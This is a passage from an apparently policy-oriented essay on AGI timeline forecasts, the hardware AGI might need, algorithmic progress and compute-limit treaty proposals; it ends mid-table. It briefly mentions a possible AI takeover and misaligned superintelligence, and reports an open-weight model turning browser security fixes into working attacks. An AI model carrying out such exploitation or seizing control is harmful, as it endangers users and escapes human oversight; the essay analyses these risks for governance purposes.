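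Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* report of 2020 added algorithmic progress. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so Cotra forecast *effective compute*, which accounts for both chips and algorithms, and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's model of 2023 also included the research that AI would do. It originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

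The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. Kurzweil and Legg may turn out to be close, but many people have predicted AGI over the decades, and some were bound to look good today. The method's basic weakness is still that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that AGI needs as much computing power as the brain has.

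### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public model, released by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, combines several of these methods. Its main milestone on the way to AGI is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. More exactly, the milestone is reached when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

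The model starts with METR's time horizons and a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then projects how much compute and how many researchers the leading company will have, and how much its AI will speed up further research. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, the group runs the model many times with different values and gets a range of dates. The group says only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

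In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2032, with a 10% chance of it coming by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it coming after 2085. Both had adjusted the model's output using their own judgment. Lifland later wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that their overall views probably differed most in their intuitions about how fast coding agents would improve.

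One of the model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

Small changes in the effort needed for each doubling of the time horizon can greatly change a forecast. If each doubling takes 10% less effort than the last, the total effort is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10, so the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times the effort of the first doubling. If each doubling instead takes 10% more effort than the last, the first nine alone take almost 14 times the effort of the first. One reason to expect doublings to get easier is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite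 horizon. But we can't tell from the data so far when that effect begins.

### A simpler model

Kwa also built a model with only eight parameters that does not use time horizons at all. It follows four quantities. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *C* is compute, *L* is human research labor, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

- research output: R = (L ÷ (1 − f))ᵃ × Cᶜ
- growth of software efficiency: R × S¹⁻ᵇ
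- share of tasks automated: f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows

People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and if AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents *a* and *c* set how much extra labor and compute help, and *b* sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterward. With these inputs, the model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The model is conservative in some ways, since its AI never automates the last tasks and the AI's abilities never take off as they can in the larger model.

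Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In this model, the date falls after 2036 only if returns diminish steeply and automation is slow. But this does not make a later date unlikely overall, because the parameter ranges are educated guesses, Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project, and the simulations vary the parameters but not the equations. METR's model also grew out of the AI Futures Model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. And an AI that does 99% of AI research may still be unable to do most other cognitive work, so 2032 is not exactly a date for AGI.

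### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder to the middle of 2028 and Lifland's to the middle of 2030. New models had kept up the fast trend, so both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon (at 80% success) that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

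By August the AI Futures Project had come to consider time horizons a weak basis for forecasting the date, for much the same reasons as Kwa, and had added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group tracks how fast uplift minus 1 grows.

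Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to the spring of 2028. This estimate, too, depends more on the pace than on the starting point. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would delay the date by about a year, while a doubling time of ten months would delay it by almost two years.

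The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The medians got a little earlier. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%.

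The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

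These forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a model that put a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model moved that milestone to around 2032. Most of the delay came from fixing the earlier model, which had a bug and ignored diminishing returns to research, rather than from new evidence about AI. Because such corrections can move a forecast by several years, its exact date is too uncertain to plan around.

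In its recent forecasts, the group also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. This makes the forecasts more useful for deciding whether they should.

### The spread in late 2026

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions to METR's estimate. Paul Christiano, known for arguing that takeoff would be gradual, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development.

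Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave a median of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert on its panel said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

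| Forecast from 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027 |
| Jurkovic, November | Superintelligence | Median early 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| METR, February | AI does 99% of AI research | Median 2032 |
| Metaculus, September | AGI, by the platform's own test | Median February 2033 |
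| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April and May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts, April and May | The same | Median 2050 |

These forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An AI could automate AI research years before it masters the last of thousands of occupations. But definitions don't explain the gap between Patel and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because Patel's date is about 20 years earlier even though his milestone is, if anything, harder. The panel answered in the spring, before most of the year's surprises, and some members may have changed their minds since, but the rest of the gap is real disagreement.

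Much of the uncertainty about when AGI could be built is about whether today's methods are enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, according to Sarma and colleagues. In 2024 LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Between 2026 and 2032, developers may also run out of good public text written by people, and nobody knows how well AI-generated data can replace it.

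Kokotajlo answers that AI has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. Two limits still seemed plausible to him in December 2025: AI does not keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more examples than they do. But he suspects that AI could automate AI research without overcoming either limit, and that the automated researchers would then overcome both. If he is right, the weaknesses of current models are weak evidence of how far away AGI is. How quickly automated research would lead to further advances is a question about takeoff.

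### How good have past forecasts been?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but many predictions about progress towards it can already be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

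Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

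This record should make us less confident in forecasts that AGI is far off, especially those from people who made these mistakes. It also gives us less reason to trust superforecasters on AI, because they did worse than the experts even on short-term questions.

Forecasts have underestimated AI progress for eighteen months, but this does not show that AGI is near. The errors are not independent, because one surprise, such as the success of reinforcement learning, can raise revenue and many benchmark scores at once. They may therefore come from only one or two real mistakes. Benchmarks and revenue are also imperfect signs of general ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that when developers aim at a benchmark, a high score becomes weaker evidence of the skill it was meant to measure. And we cannot tell from past underestimates how much further there is to go.

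Forecasters have also predicted progress too early. Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010, and it did not arrive. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That is close for such an aggressive scenario, but the scenario was still too fast. The record therefore supports moving dates earlier while keeping a wide range around them. Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the general shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific year as a weak one.

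### Acting too early and acting too late

Sarma and colleagues examine a common argument that governments should plan for the early dates because acting too late is worse than acting too early. A government that acts before it needs to loses money and credibility, but one that acts after somebody has built AGI may achieve nothing. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may come into use without safeguards. If it takes until 2050, the government has only paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

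Sarma and colleagues also give the case against early precautions. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules favor large companies, which can afford to comply, and discourage research, though nobody can measure how much. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so governments easily overlook them. Taken far enough, the argument for precaution would justify almost any measure, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore favor measures that help on any timeline, but for security and safety they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

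Their reasoning works well for preparation, its intended purpose, but much less well for a halt. Testing laboratories would still be useful if AGI came late, whereas a halt would mostly have stopped something that was not yet close. If governments stopped frontier AI in 2027 and AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2047, people would lose 20 years of better AI, including whatever it would have done for medicine and science.

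An early halt could also lose the political support that its inspectors and treaties would need for years. If the halt succeeded, nobody could see when AGI would have arrived without it, so critics could always say that the forecasts were wrong. A government that justified a halt by announcing that AGI is near might also encourage countries outside the halt to race, since optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues note.

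Whether halting AGI development too late is worse than halting it too early depends on how dangerous AGI is. If AGI is fairly safe, a late halt does little harm because the halt was not very important. If AGI could lead to a misaligned superintelligence, the harm from a late halt could be permanent, while governments can lift a halt that came too early. So a late halt is clearly worse only to someone who already thinks the danger is substantial.

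A government that wants to prevent AGI should plan for dates earlier than the median, and should expect its halt to look premature. Under Lifland's forecast from December 2025, a government that wanted at most a 10% chance of AGI arriving before its halt would need the halt in force by the middle of 2027, about five years before the median date. That halt would have a 50% chance of coming at least five years before AGI would otherwise have been built, and a 10% chance of coming more than half a century before.

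Very short timelines also rule out some kinds of halt. Jurkovic thinks that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months. He recommends pressing the AI companies and the state of California to act, and turning to the federal government if there is a much worse incident than the one at Hugging Face. An international treaty would probably take too long. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. A government can reduce this problem by creating the legal powers and training the inspectors before it decides on a halt. These preparations take years, and they would cost far less than a halt if AGI turns out to be decades away.

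## How much hardware does AGI need?

Inspectors could find and count the chips for an AGI that fills a data center, but not for one that runs on a home computer. Estimates support both possibilities, partly because "the hardware for AGI" can mean three things.

A developer trains each AGI model only once, but running it takes computation the whole time it is in use. Discovering how to train it also takes computation for experiments, including the ones that fail. Someone who steals a finished AGI needs only enough hardware to run it. Someone who learns the training method from a paper can skip the experiments but still has to train the model.

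### Counting the brain's operations

The human brain is the only system with general intelligence so far, so most estimates of the hardware needed to run an AGI start with the brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for one of the most thorough estimates, which he produced for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, through connections called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, multiplies three numbers:

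FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what one spike does at one synapse. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

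These figures are estimates of what would be enough, not of the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use fewer.

Other methods give very different answers. One measures how much computation a program needs to do the job of a small part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, this gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The low end comes from Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and the high end from neural networks that predict the retina's actual output. Carlsmith takes the high figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

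### Would a gaming computer be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues for the lower part of Carlsmith's range. He counts 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵, because most neurons have fewer connections than the large ones in the cortex. He expects spike rates closer to 0.1 per second and allows only one FLOP per spike, because much of what a synapse does looks like simple logic. These assumptions give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

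Byrnes considers even 10¹⁴ a very generous upper limit, because an AGI would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is orders of magnitude faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He guesses that skipping the imitation reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but admits he has no justification for that number.

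The RTX 4090, a graphics card for expensive gaming computers, can do 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes therefore gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from 2023 with this card could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is much harder than most paid work. His estimate is for a mature AGI, about three years after the method became widely known, and the first one could need far more hardware.

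His conclusion depends heavily on how much computation each spike takes. If it takes 100 FLOP, the same calculation gives up to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 120 graphics cards. An AI company could easily afford that many, but few people have them at home.

Byrnes reports that in 2023 the median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus was that AGI would need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it is first demonstrated, which is 3,000 times his own figure. He suspects the forecasters were picturing a scaled-up version of existing models, without important new algorithms. The only specific argument he found among their comments came from Aguirre, who expected evolution to have brought neurons close to the physical limit on energy per operation. If that were true, the brain's energy use would imply that it does a great deal of computation. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy on moving signals, which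 isn't computation.

Yudkowsky's estimate is the lowest. He said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. But he thought it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that, so his claim has little bearing on what governments should do in the next few decades. Byrnes knows of no written justification for that estimate.

The last column of this table divides each estimate by the rated speed of one RTX 4090.

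| Estimate | FLOP/s to run one AGI | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | Less than 1 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | About 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | About 12 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | About 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3×10¹⁷ | About 3,600 |

### Memory may be the tighter limit

A computer also has to store the AGI's knowledge and read it fast enough. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and can read about 1,000 GB per second, a rate called its bandwidth. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100,000 GB, about 4,000 times what the card can hold.

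Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less than that. He first estimated that it holds no more than about 10 GB, partly because language models fit more facts than any person knows into a modest amount of memory. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

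The revision from 10 GB to 100 GB may matter more than he suggests. The card could hold 10 GB and read all of it 100 times per second, but only a quarter of 100 GB would fit. The AGI would then have to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory and load it when needed. That may be possible, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain as a computer, has a more basic objection. Graphics chips reach their rated speed only when they multiply large tables of numbers with few zeros. Most neurons have no connection to most others, so a graphics chip that simulated the brain would mostly be multiplying by zero. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell estimates that this raises the requirement from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also thinks bandwidth alone would require 100 RTX 4090s.

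Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* adds that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a network as large as the brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies at once. If this is right, nobody could run an AGI at home, but a small data center could run a thousand.

Byrnes answers that an AGI needs the brain's knowledge and methods, not its wiring. He calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about a tenth as much computation per "thought" as the brain's language areas, so he doubts that the brain has its huge number of synapses in order to save computation. Cannell thinks GPT-3 and the language areas use about the same amount, and they can't settle the disagreement without a working AGI.

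### Training: a lifetime or a data center?

Someone who is 32 years old has lived for about a billion seconds. If the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the computation behind everything that person has learned is:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ FLOP

AI companies use far more than this. Training GPT-4 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, over ten thousand times the lifetime figure. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

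By Cannell's figures, training GPT-3 took 3×10²³ FLOP, which is more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. GPT-3 was far from AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2020.

The main difference is that people learn from much less data. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 read 100 to 1,000 times as much text as a person takes in. People and AI differ even more in how much computation training takes compared with use. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million.

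Nobody has a settled explanation for this. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans did not live long enough for evolution to take advantage of that. Byrnes thinks this is partly right, but that the main reason is that the brain and a language model use different algorithms.

The lifetime figure matters only if somebody finds an algorithm that learns as much from limited experience as the brain does. It also assumes that evolution hasn't already given people the equivalent of millions of lifetimes of learning, which a developer would need more computation to reproduce. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes doubts that evolution provided so much, arguing that the genome is too small to specify a complicated design and that people invented science and computers with brains that evolved for life on the African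 savannah.

The comparison also depends on the estimate of how much computation it takes to run a brain. At the top of Carlsmith's range, running one for a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the highest estimate for training GPT-4, and most of the gap disappears.

Even 10²³ FLOP is a lot for a home computer. One RTX 4090 would need about 38 years at its full rated speed. A thousand of them would need two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that about one gaming card would be enough to train an AGI from scratch. Doing that in a practical amount of time would require an algorithm that needs much less than 10²³ FLOP. Byrnes expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could use it.

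### How quickly does the requirement fall?

Whatever the first AGI takes to train, later ones will probably take less, thanks to algorithmic progress.

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). Using data on language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach the same performance halved about every 8.4 months, roughly a threefold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

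Newer estimates that cover more of the training process are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale to compare old models with new ones. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a sixfold reduction per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how quickly developers in 2023–2025 could match a capability others had already reached. One way of averaging the data gives 60-fold a year and another gives 16-fold.

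Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier studies, reviews this evidence and calls it shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks quickly become too easy to show a long trend. Ho's best guess, which he says could easily change, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

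| Source | What it covers | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Epoch AI | Scores on many benchmarks | About 6× |
| Ho's 2026 review | All training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Matching what others have already achieved, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Suppose the first AGI takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it shrinks by a factor of three each year, 10²³ FLOP would be enough after about eight years. At a factor of ten this would take four years, and at a factor of 60 little more than two. Chips also improve. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or almost 60-fold per decade. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably stop working if one consumer graphics card could train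 a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Do small computers benefit as much?

The usual estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading for anyone with little hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured. It undid recent improvements to a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed for the same performance. Most made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, along with others from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012–2023.

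Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In the experiments, according to Ho's review, a Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3×10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it would be several hundred times as efficient at the scale of training in 2023. So a developer could just make the same Transformer larger every year and still seem to be making algorithmic progress.

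This is reassuring for anyone who hopes to prevent AGI by keeping training small, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the extrapolation goes to 10²³. They also left out better data, which may account for much of the recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers who could use only small computers might look for, and find, algorithms that work well on those.

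GPT-2 is a good example of progress at small scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019, and a program called nanochat now reaches the same performance for $73, in three hours on eight chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, splits this 600-fold saving into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips. Leaving out cheaper hardware, the other three cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or roughly by half each year. That is slower than most of the estimates above, but it would still make a limit on small training runs ineffective within a decade or so.

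### The compute needed for discovery

Nobody can calculate how much compute it will take to discover an unknown method, but past discoveries give some idea. Until 2022, developers made their language models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. Correcting this mistake took a series of very large training runs, according to Byrnes, and the correction made little difference to small models. If the discoveries that lead to AGI are like this one, only organizations with a lot of compute will make them.

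The Transformer's advantage is much easier to see. A run of 3×10¹⁶ FLOP is enough to show a 26-fold gain over the LSTM, and an RTX 4090 at full speed would finish it in about six minutes. Somebody with the right idea could have tested it at home. But those six minutes cover only the test that worked, and researchers usually have to try many ideas that fail.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that AGI will come from a discovery that needs little hardware. Byrnes thinks that language models will never become AGI and that a different, fairly simple learning algorithm will replace them. He guesses that getting from this algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He says the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions of person-years for the same step.

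Byrnes's main evidence is the brain, which shows that such an algorithm exists but not that people will find it soon. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking, and they still disagree about how the cortex works. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote this in June 2025, so it is harder to be confident that they will stall. But even if they lead to AGI, a method that needs much less hardware could exist, and an AGI might find it.

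### What a home computer can run today

There is better evidence about how fast existing abilities reach ordinary computers. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* compared the best models with the best *open-weight* models that fit on one gaming graphics card. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can download and run them. A card costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

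According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, in June 2023 with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights. Two years later, EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% with 32 billion weights.

Small models have improved since then. A May 2026 ranking on the website Intelligibberish (2026) gives Qwen 3.6 27B a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in software. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, a compressed version of this model writes 30 to 40 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which is faster than most people read. The same ranking gives Gemma 4 31B 89.2% on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. So a good gaming computer can now run a capable programming and mathematics assistant without an internet connection.

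The largest open-weight models are better but don't fit on one card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, though the gap in hacking is six to seven months. It also describes how GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a model running on one gaming card will match the slightly older GLM 5.2 in about 18 months. If so, home computers may be able to run a model nearly as capable as GLM 5.3 by around the end of 2027.

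These models show that once a large model has an ability, the hardware needed for that ability shrinks quickly. None of them is an AGI, so an AGI might not fit on a home computer. But if AGI follows the same pattern, people could run one at home within a year or two of its first appearance in a data center, provided somebody publishes or steals the weights.

But small models depend on large ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the historical rate for training, and treats the two rates as consistent. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence and that running costs fall mainly because of *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

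Distillation can save a lot of compute. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. But somebody had to train the larger teacher model first. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier come mostly from more compute, while developers' know-how mainly helps them fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models. If this continues, a halt on large training runs would also slow progress in small models, although these could keep improving for a while by learning from existing large models.

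## Could limits on hardware prevent AGI?

AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone who obtains algorithms or data can copy them and hide the copies, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, watch and switch off. Most plans for preventing AGI therefore start with hardware.

A limit on hardware could probably stop developers from training the leading models as long as those models need very large training runs. But any fixed limit gets weaker as better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so whether it could prevent AGI depends a lot on how long it would last.

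### Why chips are the usual target

The standard unit in this debate is Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies train leading models on thousands of them.

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add that just three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and they consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. If necessary, governments could halt production at the handful of existing plants. China's growing chip industry will give inspectors more plants to watch, but tracking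 new chips still looks like the easiest part of enforcing limits on hardware.

Most plans limit training rather than use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* adds that governments have no way to prove to each other that they have deleted a dangerous model. Training leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

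### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written out a full treaty, led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may do a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that already exists.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site.
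- Countries may not allow research that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines the inspections.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Countries would have 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites. People could keep using existing AI models, but if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn them off. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The United States and China could also cap yearly chip production, so that a country that quit the treaty would not have a huge stock of chips for building superintelligence.

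Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute because inspectors can measure it in advance, unlike a model's abilities. They set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms. The limit is also slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier Chinese model, which leaves some room for algorithms to improve. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already over the limit. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. For example, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

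The limit on chips would help enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore do a run that needs approval without asking for it, but a banned run would be impractical. A lower limit on chips would be safer but harder to enforce, because Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, while sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

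### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give a figure for the largest legal training run. They are Scher and colleagues' treaty, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The highest of the four limits is a thousand times the lowest.

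| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No ban, but monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
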